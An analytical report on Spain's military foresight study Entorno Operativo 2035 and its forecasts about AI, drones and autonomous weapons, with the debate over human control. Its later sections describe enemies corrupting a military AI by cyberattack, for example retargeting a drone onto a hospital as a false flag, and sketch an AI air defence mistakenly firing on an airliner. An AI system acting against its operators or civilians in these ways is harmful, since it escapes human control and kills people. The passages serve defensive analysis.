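# Spain's Entorno Operativo 2035 on artificial intelligence and autonomous systems

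## What the study is and how it was made

*Entorno Operativo 2035* ("Operating Environment 2035") is the Spanish armed forces' official study of the conditions in which they expect to fight and operate in 2035. It covers the threats Spain may face, the missions its forces will carry out, and the changes in people, doctrine and equipment those missions will require. It also covers artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems as tools for both Spain and its adversaries. Many armed forces publish such studies, and the Spanish study draws on those of neighbouring countries.

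*Entorno Operativo 2035* was written by the Joint Centre for Concept Development (Centro Conjunto de Desarrollo de Conceptos, CCDC), where the Spanish forces develop new military concepts. Spain's Ministry of Defence published the first edition in Spanish and English in 2019; the English version is Ministerio de Defensa's *Operating Environment 2035*. A revised edition, CCDC's *Entorno Operativo 2035* (2022), followed in September 2022. The chief of the defence staff signed the foreword to each edition.

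The CCDC wrote the study for the people who decide on the design of the armed forces, as a starting point for military planning. It also wrote for the Spanish public, whose awareness of defence it considers too low. To help reach the public, INCIPE, a Spanish foreign-policy institute, and the ministry ran a seminar in October 2023 titled *The Operational Environment 2035*. The chief of the Joint Staff gave the closing speech.

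### The futures programme

The study began at CESEDEN, Spain's higher centre for national defence studies, which launched a "futures programme" in 2017 and divided the work between two bodies. The Spanish Institute for Strategic Studies (Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos, IEEE) handled the political level and wrote a survey of geopolitical trends up to 2040. The Ministerio de Defensa later also issued the survey in Portuguese as *Panorama de tendências geopolíticas* (2020). The CCDC, then still part of CESEDEN, handled the military level and examined what those trends would mean for armed forces in 2035.

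UPM's *Retos tecnológicos para la Transformación de las FAS* (2019), a talk given at a university event that December, takes Spain's 2017 National Security Strategy as its framework and describes the IEEE's survey and the CCDC's military study as jointly setting the strategic context for the armed forces. Relying on the survey meant the CCDC did not have to produce its own theory of world politics, but a mistake in the survey could carry over directly into the military study.

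### The method of 2019

The CCDC worked in three stages. It started from the IEEE's trend analysis and a detailed review of comparable studies by the armed forces of neighbouring countries. In the second stage, 94 experts from various military organisations used data-collection software to refine the conclusions of that review. In the third, people from business and universities joined to offer alternative and critical readings and to help spot "black swans", which are rare, unexpected events that start outside the military field but could seriously affect security.

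This kind of procedure is good at collecting what a military establishment already knows and at catching omissions. The CCDC makes a similar assessment in the 2022 revision, calling the result largely a reflection of the armed forces' own thinking. The method provides weaker evidence about what 2035 will be like. The 94 experts worked on conclusions drawn partly from allied studies, so the Spanish study's agreement with those studies comes partly from using them and should not count as independent confirmation. The outside critics came in only after two rounds of military work had settled most of the framework.

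It is also hard to tell how firmly the experts held any given view. The 2019 edition's account of its method gives the number of military experts but not the questions they answered, how much their answers varied or where they disagreed. The first chapter gives likelihoods only in words. For example, continued crises and conflicts are "very likely", and the probability of a conventional war between states is "low but does exist".

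Other Spanish researchers have used a method that does record disagreement, the Policy Delphi, in which experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds and the organisers report how the answers divide. Silvia Vicente and Rafa Martínez describe the technique in the opening chapter of CEPC's *Repensando el papel de las FFAA* (2025). The research project REPENFAS21 used it to ask whether a single European army would exist by 2035. Of its experts, 63 per cent thought this unlikely and a further 17 per cent not at all likely, but they split evenly on whether such an army would be desirable. These percentages are not the probability of a European army either, but a planner can see from them where the experts largely agree and where they are divided. The CCDC's method provides no equivalent.

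Entorno Operativo 2035, written in 2019, covers seven threats: international armed conflict, fragile and failed states, organised crime, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and disinformation. It applies the same questions to each (who the adversary would be, which interest is at stake, with whom Spain would act, where, how, and with what means). This makes the threats easy to compare in kind, but the study doesn't weight or rank them, which matters because it covers so many.

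Two events soon tested the 2019 edition's forecasts. It listed "possible epidemics and pandemics" last among its risks, after climate change and industrial accidents, and COVID-19 arrived within about a year of publication. The list was right to include pandemics, but it gave planners no reason to prioritize them over the other risks. The 2019 edition also expected classic confrontations between states to become less likely, though it did not rule them out and recommended that Spain keep credible conventional forces for that reason. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The invasion does not refute the forecast that the probability of such wars was "low but does exist", because that forecast is consistent with almost any outcome. However, the expected downward trend now looks wrong. The 2022 text dropped that tone and described general rearmament and a growing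 probability of hybrid conflicts (which mix military and non-military means) "even in the heart of Europe".

General Fernando Alejandre Martínez, then chief of the defence staff, wrote in the study's first foreword that accurate prediction is impossible. The CCDC calls its work foresight, meaning structured reasoning about several possible futures to guide decisions now. Even so, the first chapter mostly describes one environment rather than several possible environments that planners could test a force against.

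### Why 2035, and what an operating environment is

The choice of 2035 was practical. Allied countries use similar horizons, and Spain's defence planning rules treat anything more than fifteen years away as the long term. The year met that definition when General Alejandre signed the first edition's foreword in December 2018, seventeen years ahead, but it was only thirteen years away by the time of the 2022 revision. In 2022 the CCDC added that much of the present would still hold in 2035, whereas uncertainty grows too large beyond about fifteen years.

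As for the term itself, the 2022 revision takes its definition from the Spanish forces' joint glossary. An operating environment is the set of conditions, circumstances and influences, fixed and variable, that affect how a force uses its capabilities and takes decisions in an operation. The CCDC includes in this:

- the actors, whether states or not, and the relations between them
- their strategies and their means
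- the domains in which they operate, which are land, sea, aerospace, cyberspace and the cognitive domain (people's perceptions and beliefs)
- wider factors such as the political context and public opinion.

The definition of the operating environment covers almost everything. In 2019, Entorno Operativo 2035 made it more specific by separating what changes in war from what it treats as permanent. Violence and enmity, chance and friction, and political purpose are classed as permanent features of every armed conflict. The operating environment is the part that changes, so it is worth studying again every few years.

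Both editions describe the environment of 2035 using a scheme called VUCA, which stands for volatility, uncertainty, complexity and ambiguity. The CCDC found it in the foresight documents of allied countries. The scheme pairs each of the four conditions with an effect and a quality that the armed forces will need in response.

| Condition | Meaning | Effect | Quality needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | Fast change of shifting character | Trends are hard to identify; instability grows | Vision |
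| Uncertainty | Unpredictable events with unknown results | Risks, threats and opportunities are hard to anticipate | Understanding |
| Complexity | Many causes that affect one another | Decisions become harder | Clarity |
| Ambiguity | Several possible readings of the same events | Forces lack a clear picture of the situation | Agility |

Ambiguity can arise when a government cannot establish who was responsible for a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign, and the CCDC expects adversaries to exploit this. Under uncertainty, the 2022 text lists developments still at too early a stage to judge their impact, including AI, the medium-term effects of the war in Ukraine, and the growth of grey-zone activity, meaning hostile acts kept below the threshold of open armed conflict.

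VUCA lists reasons why forecasting is hard but makes no forecasts. It also casts doubt on the study's own method, since the 2022 text describes trend projection as one of the main tools of foresight and acknowledges that volatility makes it very difficult. The text concludes that the forces should try to anticipate events but must accept that some of their operations will be reactive. It keeps VUCA over newer alternatives such as BANI (brittle, anxious, nonlinear, incomprehensible) for consistency with other strategic documents in force. Consistency is a reasonable ground for that choice, but it doesn't establish whether VUCA is the best scheme available.

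### The three operational contexts

The second chapter of each edition moves from the environment to the missions. The 2019 edition called its three settings "operational scenarios", which is slightly misleading because they are kinds of task, not alternative futures. The revision calls them "operational contexts".

Military defence comes first, and the CCDC treats it as the reason the armed forces exist. This context ranges from everyday tasks, such as the round-the-clock surveillance of Spanish waters and airspace, to large-scale, high-intensity combat that could absorb the entire capacity of the forces. The 2022 text explicitly includes such combat in its summary of the context and also adds operations in cyberspace, outer space and the cognitive domain.

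The second context is the projection of stability abroad, usually through international organisations or coalitions. Peacekeeping is the typical case, but this context also includes collective defence beyond Spain's borders. A Spanish unit fighting to defend a NATO ally would fall under it, even if the fighting were as intense as any in the first context. The study divides the contexts by the national interest at stake rather than the level of violence, so missions in the same context may need different equipment.

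In the third context, the security and well-being of citizens, the forces support other parts of the state. They might help civil authorities in an emergency such as COVID-19, and the CCDC judges that the pandemic strengthened an existing trend towards more such work. This context also includes counter-terrorism, protecting critical infrastructure and evacuating civilians from danger abroad.

### The 2022 revision

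The CCDC had planned from the start to revise the study every three years, in step with the defence planning cycle. New defence directives opened a cycle in 2020, so a revision was due regardless of world events. The work overlapped with the pandemic, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the invasion of Ukraine. From these, Entorno Operativo 2035 draws the general lesson that change can be sudden and lead somewhere unknown, and that events may prove any closed, authoritative scheme wrong at any moment. Some of its more specific conclusions rest on thin evidence. For example, it treats Russia's poor performance in Ukraine as a sign of what happens to an army that has prepared for the previous war, though Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón signed the foreword on 8 June 2022, less than four months into the full-scale war.

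By then the CCDC had moved from CESEDEN to the new Force Development Division of the Joint Staff. The move brought it closer to the officers who use its work, but also took it out of an institution devoted to study. That may make it harder to deliver unwelcome conclusions, although nothing in the revision shows that this happened.

The method stayed much the same. Military and civilian experts took part in several rounds of consultation, with contributors from industry, universities and the diplomatic service, but the introduction gives no figure comparable to the first edition's 94. The IEEE revised its trends survey at the same time, and the two teams coordinated throughout. In a shift of emphasis that matters for AI, the authors expected most features of 2035 to be stronger versions of what already existed, and named disruptive technologies as the main thing that could upset that expectation.

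### A successor in preparation

In the revision, the CCDC also said it was considering changes to the next version but had not decided on them. The study would move from a three-year to a six-year cycle, with publication in the year before each new military planning cycle and a horizon beyond 2040.

Work has since begun on a successor, *Entorno Operativo 2045* (EO45). The Defence Staff's (EMAD) *Workshop on 'Operational Environment 2045'* (2025) reports that the Joint Staff's foresight section held a workshop at CESEDEN in April 2025 for people under 35, with 50 military and civilian participants. The aim was to hear from those who will be in charge by 2045. EMAD's *Boletín Informativo Nº48* (2026) announced the last of four planned workshops for 27 and 28 May 2026, where international experts were to analyse the forces driving the future environment and the scenarios that might result. If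 the finished text sets out several scenarios, it will fill one of the clearer gaps in the 2035 study.

The bulletins, which give an unofficial view, also suggest the likely emphasis. The May issue calls technological acceleration the main driving force of the future operating environment, and the strategic foresight item in EMAD's July issue, *Boletín Informativo Nº50* (2026), covers the same subject. That issue still lists the 2035 study under publications. As of early December 2026 there was no sign of a published EO45, so the 2022 revision is still the current edition, with its target date nine years away.

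## What it expects AI and uncrewed systems to do

### The technology lists

The CCDC covers technology mainly in the third chapter of each edition, as part of the equipment the armed forces will need. The 2019 edition selects five families of technology for their military interest, and AI is not one of them. The CCDC mentions AI there as an aid that would let uncrewed vehicles work with less supervision and help analysts turn data into knowledge.

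The five families follow American priorities, as the CCDC acknowledges, and come from two US sources from 2014. One was the "Third Offset Strategy", a Pentagon plan to keep the United States ahead of any military rival through a technological leap. The other was a US National Defense University study, apparently Kadtke and Wells's *Policy Challenges of Accelerating Technological Change*, which is listed in the revision's bibliography. The table compares these sources, as the CCDC reports them, with the two Spanish lists.

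| Technology | US sources of 2014 | 2019 edition | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | University study, in an appendix, grouped with robotics | Aid to other technologies | Named first |
| Robotics and autonomous systems | Both | One of the five families | Listed |
| Big data (datasets too large for ordinary software) | Third Offset | One of the five families | Listed |
| Energy generation and storage | University study | One of the five families | Listed |
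| Directed energy (lasers and microwaves as weapons) | University study | One of the five families | Listed |
| New materials and advanced manufacturing | Both | One of the five families | Listed |
| Biotechnology | University study | Not a family | Not listed |
| Quantum computing | Neither | Mentioned under big data | Named second |

AI probably ranked so low in 2019 because the Spanish list reproduced choices that American planners had made four years earlier, and AI had advanced a good deal in the meantime.

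For the revision, the CCDC took its list of technologies from a different source, the Spanish defence ministry's 2020 technology and innovation strategy. AI comes first, ahead of quantum computing and information management, but the order is weak evidence of priority because the CCDC does not describe the list as a ranking. There is stronger evidence in other passages, where the CCDC expects AI, robotics and autonomous systems with lethal capability to become far more prominent in the defence of Spain and wants AI tools in "analysis, decision and execution". Foro de Empresas Innovadoras (2025), a Spanish business forum, expected the ministry to prepare an update of the 2020 strategy in 2025–2026 and was sure that AI would feature strongly in it.

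AI had already become more prominent before the revision. In the December 2019 talk published by the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid (UPM), the speaker covered the same five families but added that AI was "essential", alongside big data and robotics, both to make weapons more autonomous and to support decisions. A separate CCDC study of the military uses of AI, automation and robotics appears to date from about 2020. The revision's bibliography lists a 2021 study by the state engineering company ISDEFE on introducing AI into the army but not the CCDC study, so it is unclear how much the CCDC's own work on AI shaped the 2022 text.

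### From sensor to commander

Most of what the CCDC expects from AI concerns information. Neither edition sets out the whole process in one place, but their passages on data fit together as a chain. Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a column of vehicles at night:

1. The drone's camera is one of many sensors. Others may have picked up the same column by radar or by its radio signals, in different formats.
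2. The drone sends its video to the combat cloud, a network in which every authorised user or platform both contributes and receives essential information.
3. Software puts the data into a common format, stores them and merges them. AI then looks for patterns and might conclude, for example, that the vehicles are an artillery unit on the move.
4. A display presents this conclusion to people in a form they can take in quickly, such as a map.
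5. A commander decides what to do, with help from decision-support software, and sends orders back through the network.

The CCDC hopes that everyone "from the commander to the combatant" will share the same picture of the situation, and that decisions will come faster than the enemy can match. The 2019 edition adds that commanders could often take intelligence straight from shared databases, which would make some intermediate ranks unnecessary.

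In the 2019 talk, the speaker called the goal "decision superiority", a term used by the US and Australian air forces. According to the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid text, decisions should be based on true and complete information and made very quickly. These aims can conflict, since waiting for a second sensor to confirm the artillery unit improves accuracy but delays the officer's decision. Neither the talk nor the revision gives a rule for when to stop waiting.

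### Where the chain can break

The CCDC identifies several weak points, the most obvious being communications. The 2019 edition warns that forces may have to fight without satellite navigation, radio links or the internet, which would make heavy dependence on technology a weakness. It recommends equipment that can work in such conditions and training in "old" procedures. The revision calls for resilient or alternative systems. It also points out that guerrillas and terrorists who use little technology may gain an advantage because they don't rely on networks.

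Physical conditions can stop the chain even earlier. *Boletín Nº47* (2026), a CCDC monthly bulletin, describes how extreme cold thickens lubricants and drains batteries, which makes drones and command systems almost impossible to use in some places. A US company and an Australian company are developing batteries to deal with this.

Both editions also warn that too much information can overwhelm operators, so the display must be clear without leaving out anything important to the operation. This is hard to achieve, because software that filters out more information is also more likely to remove something operators need. The CCDC does not say how much error would be acceptable or how the forces should test for it.

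The CCDC also expects adversaries to try to break into Spanish systems and read or alter what commanders see, possibly in real time, and it relies on cyber defence to stop them. In the talk, the speaker said that designers should plan from the start for cyberattacks that could corrupt AI. The combat cloud makes tampering more dangerous, since a false report that enters a shared network can reach every unit at once.

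An enemy can also deceive the sensors by physical means, which cyber defence can't prevent. EMAD's July 2026 bulletin links to reports of Russian lorries painted in bold patterns to confuse AI-enabled drones, and of Russian aircraft covered with tyres to defeat weapons that recognise targets by matching images. The revision's passages on data and displays omit this kind of deception, although armies have long used camouflage and can now use it against AI.

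The CCDC is also too optimistic when it writes that the shared picture will seek to eliminate the "fog of war", the uncertainty in which commanders have to act. The 2019 edition lists uncertainty about the opponent's actions among the permanent features of armed conflict, and the revision's first chapter expects more of it. AI may reduce some of the uncertainty about where things are, but establishing what an enemy intends will be much harder, especially if the enemy knows it is under AI surveillance. The revision also warns that a faster pace will make mistaken analyses and actions harder to correct.

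The 2026 war with Iran is a large-scale example of the chain. *IA en tiempos de guerra* (Notario, 2026), a set of slides for a summer course, describes a US system called Maven that combined drone video, satellite images, radar data and military databases during operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026 according to Pucará, a Spanish-language defence portal. The system is very close to what the CCDC described, and it was in use nine years before 2035.

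Notario's slides give two inconsistent figures, more than 1,000 targets in 12 hours and one target every 86 seconds. A thousand targets in 12 hours would be one every 43 seconds, while at one every 86 seconds a thousand would take a full day. At either rate, one person checking each target in turn would have less than a minute and a half per target. The slides support the CCDC's forecast about speed, but they do not show how many of the targets were correct, so they do not establish whether decisions would also improve, as the CCDC hopes.

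### The roles of uncrewed systems

In 2019 the CCDC considered the use of uncrewed vehicles "limited and restricted to very specific applications", despite fast-growing demand. It also preferred to call them remotely piloted systems, because a person was usually still steering. By 2022 it had a long list of tasks that such systems already performed:

- surveillance, finding targets and supporting artillery
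- relaying communications and electronic warfare
- clearing mines and detecting improvised bombs
- combat in the air, at sea and under water
- measuring nuclear, biological or chemical contamination
- carrying loads, clearing routes, and search and rescue.

The list mixes routine uses, such as surveillance, with less developed ones, such as air combat. Much of the list was familiar in Spain. In *La inteligencia artificial aplicada a la defensa*, Roldán Tudela quotes army doctrine that already gave robots and uncrewed vehicles an important role in protecting troops, finding and attacking targets, and logistics.

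The CCDC's more ambitious forecast is that mixed forces of crewed and uncrewed vehicles will be one of the most common ways of fighting, though they will be very complex to achieve. A crewed aircraft might, for instance, stay at a distance while drones under its direction attack the enemy's air defences. The CCDC claims that mixed forces will suffer fewer casualties, cost less to operate, strike more accurately and make fewer human errors, and that a force of a given size will achieve more.

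The claim about casualties is the most convincing, because a drone has no crew to lose. It also explains why the CCDC thinks commanders will accept riskier missions. The claim about cost is weaker, because the CCDC gives no figures and warns elsewhere in the chapter that the most advanced technologies make weapons notably more expensive to buy, maintain and operate. The forecast also does not distinguish between cheap drones and sophisticated uncrewed aircraft. Some human error may move from the pilot to the people who write the software or plan the mission.

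The CCDC's recent bulletins show armed forces moving in the direction it expected. *Boletín Informativo Nº42* (2025) covers German plans for uncrewed ships that would carry extra missiles for the navy's frigates, and for large uncrewed submarines to complement the crewed ones. The CCDC acknowledges possible safety and reliability problems but concludes that combining crewed and uncrewed vessels undoubtedly increases combat power. *Boletín Nº45* (2026) links to a report on US Navy F-35 pilots training to direct drones with a touchscreen tablet. These are plans and exercises, so they show what navies want but give little evidence of how mixed forces perform in combat.

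A news item from 14 April 2026 in Cámara de Zaragoza's *Informe Defensa* (2026), a digest for businesses, reports that Ukrainian forces took an enemy position using only drones and ground robots. People may have controlled them remotely, so the event doesn't prove that the machines were autonomous. But it suggests that the CCDC was somewhat cautious in 2022, when it presented uncrewed systems mostly as partners for crewed ones.

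Some of the CCDC's other examples are less relevant. Its *Boletín Informativo Nº44* (2026) describes humanoid robots at Chinese border crossings, which cost 55,000 euros each and have a battery system designed to let them work independently. It then claims that robotics is a decisive part of a revolution in military activity. That may well be true, but a trial at a border post is weak evidence of how a robot would perform under fire.

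### Cheap drones as a threat

The same machines are available to Spain's adversaries. The revision calls the hostile use of drones one of the greatest security risks because they are easy to obtain and fly, hard to detect, and able to carry ever heavier loads. Swarms can also overwhelm a defence by numbers. The CCDC lists attacks on public figures, collisions with aircraft and the bombing of critical infrastructure among the possible uses. It also warns that groups with little money or training could use drones to spread chemical or biological agents, although it notes that biological agents are difficult to produce and handle.

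Borràs Arumí (2026) similarly argues in *La IA en tiempos de guerra* that drones and AI tend to help the weaker side because they are cheap and accessible enough for poor states and non-state groups. This supports the CCDC's expectation that more actors will be able to do serious harm. It is less clear that the advantage will last, since rich states can buy far more cheap drones.

The CCDC seems to have underestimated those numbers. Its passage on the drone threat starts with non-state groups misusing aircraft, and elsewhere it expects armed forces to field fewer weapons of each type and to favour quality. That may still hold for large, expensive platforms, but the trend for drones is now towards larger numbers. EMAD's May 2026 bulletin describes Japan's plan for a coastal defence system built around a large fleet of drones, and quotes the Japanese authorities as saying that forces which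 keep to conventional combat will fall behind.

Expensive missiles are a poor defence against cheap drones. In 2019 the CCDC saw promise in lasers, which use only electricity and need no correction for wind or gravity. The November 2025 bulletin describes an Australian laser that reportedly costs less than ten cents per shot. That price excludes the cost of developing and building the weapon, a caveat the CCDC made about lasers in 2019. Another approach is to intercept the attacking drones with cheap drones. Pucará summarises an article in which Benjamin Cook writes that Ukraine offered the United States its methods, including low-cost interceptors, months before the Iran campaign. AI also has a role in defence against drones, and the CCDC's *Boletín Informativo Nº49* (2026) links to a manufacturer's account of turning military radios into AI-enabled counter-drone equipment.

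A forecast about very small drones is harder to judge. In 2019 the CCDC expected machines that imitate birds and insects to be used for surveillance in cities and, when armed with explosives, for lethal swarm attacks. The CCDC's *Boletín Informativo N.º 39* (2025) links to news of a Chinese spy drone the size of a mosquito. That fits the forecast about surveillance, but a machine of that size could carry hardly any explosive, so the attacks would need larger drones. The bulletin also covers solar-powered Russian drones that lie in wait for their targets on the Kherson front.

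### Operators far from the target

The CCDC considered the drone's main weakness to be its need for a nearby operator, whom a defender could look for. It expected 5G mobile networks to reduce this weakness by allowing control from a distance, and it did not rule out drones that would use AI to fly without an operator.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with small drones it had brought close to the airfields in lorries. By the Ukrainian account, pilots steered the drones remotely over mobile networks, and software flew some of them along a planned route when they lost their signal. The attack bears out the forecast in substance, ten years early. The CCDC was wrong only about the means, since older mobile networks were apparently enough.

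The attack also shows that distant pilots still need someone to get the drones within range, which the forecast left out. Searching for suspicious vehicles near a base therefore remains worthwhile. The defender can also shut down a public network used to control drones. Partly for this reason, some forces have gone back to a physical connection. The February 2026 bulletin describes drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which are hard to jam and keep their link inside buildings and other enclosed spaces. The FBI has taken an interest in them, which the CCDC sees as a case of military knowledge passing to the police, when technology now usually moves from civilian to military use. But a cable limits how far away the operator can be, so the trend towards distant operators is not universal.

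### Generative AI and AI agents

The revision does not mention generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, or the language models behind it. It also does not mention AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The omission is understandable, because the foreword dates from June 2022, about five months before the release of ChatGPT. But large language models already existed, and a study that names disruptive technologies as the main threat to its forecasts could reasonably have considered them.

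Some of the revision's categories are broad enough to include language models. A language model that summarises intelligence reports is an AI tool for analysis, which the CCDC asked for. But the CCDC did not foresee the range of work such tools would take on. Staff officers planning the evacuation of civilians could ask a language model to search the forces' databases, collect maps and aerial photographs, and go through public sources at the same time. The revision hardly mentions staff work of this kind, and mostly describes AI that processes sensor data or controls machines.

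Generative AI would also add a weak point to the chain from sensor to commander. The CCDC worried about displays that show too much or leave something out, and about enemies who alter the data. A language model can give a well-written answer that is false even when nobody has tampered with anything, and a commander under time pressure may have no obvious reason to doubt it. The revision proposes measures of whether decisions have worked, but these would reveal the error only after the commander had acted.

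Its treatment of cyberspace and disinformation has a similar gap. The CCDC argues that reacting case by case is too slow in cyberspace and recommends planning responses in advance. But an attacker using AI agents could change methods during the attack, and the planned responses might then be poorly suited to it. On disinformation, the 2019 edition predicted that by 2035 an excess of biased information could make it impossible to know what was true. The revision describes false news and propaganda through memes as already part of everyday life. Neither passage connects the problem to AI that can cheaply produce convincing text and images, although this is now one of the more likely ways for the prediction to come true.

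## Autonomous weapons and human control

As software improves, armed forces can delegate more of the use of force to machines, and they have to decide how much to delegate. In both editions, the CCDC wants people to keep some control over autonomous weapons, but its passages on these weapons do not specify how much.

### The position in 2019

In Ministerio de Defensa's 2019 edition, the CCDC asked whether the principles of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, would still be applicable in 2035. It named four of them:

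- distinction, which requires forces to tell combatants from civilians
- proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians for the military gain expected
- military necessity
- the prevention of unnecessary suffering.

The CCDC thought Western forces could face serious difficulties if states did not adapt the law in time. But the principle of distinction still applies to new weapons, so an officer who sends an autonomous drone into a town must spare the civilians there. It is less clear who is responsible if the drone kills a civilian because its software mistook them for a soldier. The CCDC listed both lethal capabilities in autonomous systems and responsibility for civilian casualties as subjects for new international rules.

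The CCDC also warned against a very restrictive legal framework. It argued that states might systematically break such rules, which would weaken a legal system meant to protect people. It expected some adversaries to justify weapons and methods outside the law because Western forces were stronger, and suggested that the response might involve "legal asymmetry" between the public and the aggressors. It did not explain this term, which could mean anything from extra protection for the public to looser limits on what Spanish forces may do to an aggressor.

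In the 2019 edition, the CCDC called it a challenge to define the minimum human control needed to use lethal autonomous robots "in a reasonable context", and did not offer a definition. It also wanted autonomous systems to work without constant supervision, because battlefield conditions change instantly. These aims are compatible if people set limits in advance, for example by confining a machine to one area, one type of target and one hour, but the CCDC did not discuss this kind of control.

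### The position in 2022

In the revision, the CCDC expects fully autonomous systems to be possible but writes that "at present" people must keep an appropriate degree of control over them. The words "at present" make this rule provisional. The reason may be that the software is not yet reliable enough, or that the public is not ready. The CCDC doesn't say, so a planner cannot tell what would have to change before the forces could relax the rule.

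The CCDC expects the combination of AI and lethal force to cause wide legal and public controversy. It singles out situations that demand very fast reactions, such as defence against missiles, rockets and drones. The Spanish sentence is ungrammatical and seems to be missing words, but it probably means that autonomous weapons are useful in these situations, provided their use is compatible with ethics and with the legitimacy of military operations. That condition offers little guidance, since it applies to every weapon the forces own.

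### A ship under missile attack

If a frigate's radar detects an incoming missile 20 kilometres away, the missile will arrive in about 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound. At five times the speed of sound, it will arrive in about 12 seconds. The CCDC expects hypersonic weapons, which fly at least that fast, to make current missile defences far less effective.

The crew could run the ship's defences in several ways. An officer could approve each shot, which may be feasible in 67 seconds but probably not in 12, or when several missiles arrive together. The system could fire by default unless an officer stopped it. Or the captain could switch on an automatic mode before any attack and let the system fire on its own within set limits on area and targets. A commander could defend any of these as an "appropriate" degree of control.

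| Question | What the CCDC settled in 2022 | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the shot? | People must keep appropriate control for now | Whether an officer approves each shot or only switches the system on, and who may do so |
| Against which targets? | Missiles, rockets and drones are its examples of fast threats | Crewed aircraft and boats, and objects the system cannot identify |
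| What chance is there to intervene? | No specific requirement | Whether someone must be able to stop the system, and how much time they need |

The most important gap concerns targets. A missile has no crew, so destroying one raises few moral problems unless the system has mistaken an airliner or a friendly aircraft for one. But the CCDC also suggests directed-energy weapons for protecting ships against small boats, which usually have people on board. A navy that trusts its automatic missile defence might be tempted to use the same mode against boats, and these passages do not rule that out.

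Diplomats have tried to describe such weapons more exactly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The frigate's defences would do all three in automatic mode, so they seem to fit the description even though they shoot at missiles. That would not necessarily make them illegal, because the draft includes restrictions as well as prohibitions.

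### Flexible control or binding limits

The frigate example is a good argument for the CCDC's flexible wording, because a single fixed standard would not suit both a warship at sea and a crowded city. A rule that a person must approve every shot could leave the frigate's crew defenceless against a fast missile, and it would protect few civilians on the open sea. The same rule would make much more sense in the city, where a machine could easily confuse a civilian with a fighter and an officer may have time to check.

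This flexibility is also a weakness. If "appropriate" can describe all three ways of running the ship's defences, it is no basis for refusing any of them. An enemy with faster weapons would also put commanders under pressure to accept less and less human control, each time for a plausible military reason.

Supporters of binding limits want states to settle some of these questions in advance. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a legally binding instrument in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's statement to the expert group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty welcomed the draft's mix of prohibitions and regulations and its emphasis on the human role in the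 use of force. The campaign group Article 36, in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, criticises the draft for lacking a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It considers such a ban critical for protecting civilians.

Russia, the United States and others reply that existing law is enough. Their opponents see a gap in accountability, because the law places duties on states and individuals, and a machine can't be held responsible for what it does.

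The CCDC's fear that states would break restrictive rules is most convincing as an argument against a total ban. Few navies would give up automatic missile defence, and those that did would be at a disadvantage against those that cheated. States would give up less under a treaty that allowed such defences under conditions but banned weapons that hunt people. Compliance would still be difficult to check, because a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, and an inspector looking at the airframe might see no difference. Even so, the case for binding limits is strong for weapons that choose human targets, because a mistake kills someone and split-second reactions are usually less necessary.

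### Combat between autonomous machines

The CCDC expects combat between autonomous machines with lethal capabilities to come after 2035, though it says the first instances could come sooner and that such combat seems inevitable in the longer term. The forecast is hard to prove wrong because any early case would count as a first instance. The date would be wrong only if such combat became common before 2035, with the machines on both sides choosing their own targets.

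By that standard, Ukraine's capture of a position using only drones and ground robots is weak evidence, because remote operators may have chosen every target. Some of the drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 had more autonomy, but following a planned route is much simpler than deciding what to attack.

Ukraine's interceptor drones come closer to the forecast, because they are machines built to destroy other machines. Whether one is autonomous depends on how it finds its target. If a pilot uses a video feed to pick out an attacking drone and steer towards it, the interceptor is remotely piloted. This is still largely true if software takes over for the last few seconds to keep the interceptor on the target the pilot chose. An interceptor that patrolled an area and selected targets to ram without human input would be autonomous. Even then, the combat would be autonomous on only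 one side if the opposing drone were just flying to coordinates that someone had entered before launch.

There is better evidence that weapons on one side have begun to select targets. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries already use weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones that strike independently have appeared in a few instances in conflict zones but are not yet in wide use. Neither report describes a fight between two such machines.

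The CCDC was right to allow for early cases, and the main part of its forecast has not been proved wrong. But the date now looks late, because there are still nine years to go and two pressures favour autonomy. Jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, and a defender who faces hundreds of drones at once will struggle to find a pilot for each interceptor.

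### Captured AI and AI that goes wrong by itself

Both editions describe the danger that an enemy could corrupt an AI through a cyberattack and turn it against its developers. In 2022 the CCDC added the possibility of a false-flag attack, in which the attacker makes someone else appear responsible. For example, an intruder might change the target data in a Spanish armed drone so that it hits a hospital. The wreckage would be Spanish, and the government would have to convince other countries that it had lost control of the drone. The CCDC expects such an attack to damage the original owner's image and interests as well as the target.

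If an intruder alters a weapon's software, human control helps only if it still works afterwards. An order to stop that travels through the altered software may have no effect. A separate way to cut off the weapon would be safer, but the CCDC does not ask for one in its passage on this danger.

An AI can also do harm when nobody has tampered with it. The 2019 edition's list of subjects for new rules includes robots that harm civilians or cultural property and the negative consequences of using AI in decisions, but it does not explain how such harm might come about. In the revision's paragraphs on autonomous systems, the CCDC discusses the cyberattack and expects mixed crewed and uncrewed forces to reduce human error, but it gives no comparable account of machine error.

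Suppose that during an exercise the crew tell an AI air-defence system that every aircraft it detects is simulated, but a configuration error has left it connected to live radar and real missiles. If an airliner flies into range and the system gives too little weight to signs that the aircraft is real, it may fire, even though no enemy has tampered with the system.

Cyber defence is the CCDC's main answer to corrupted systems, but in such a case there would be no intruder to find. The forces would also need to test how a system behaves when its instructions are wrong and to limit what it can reach.

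### Spain's position in international talks

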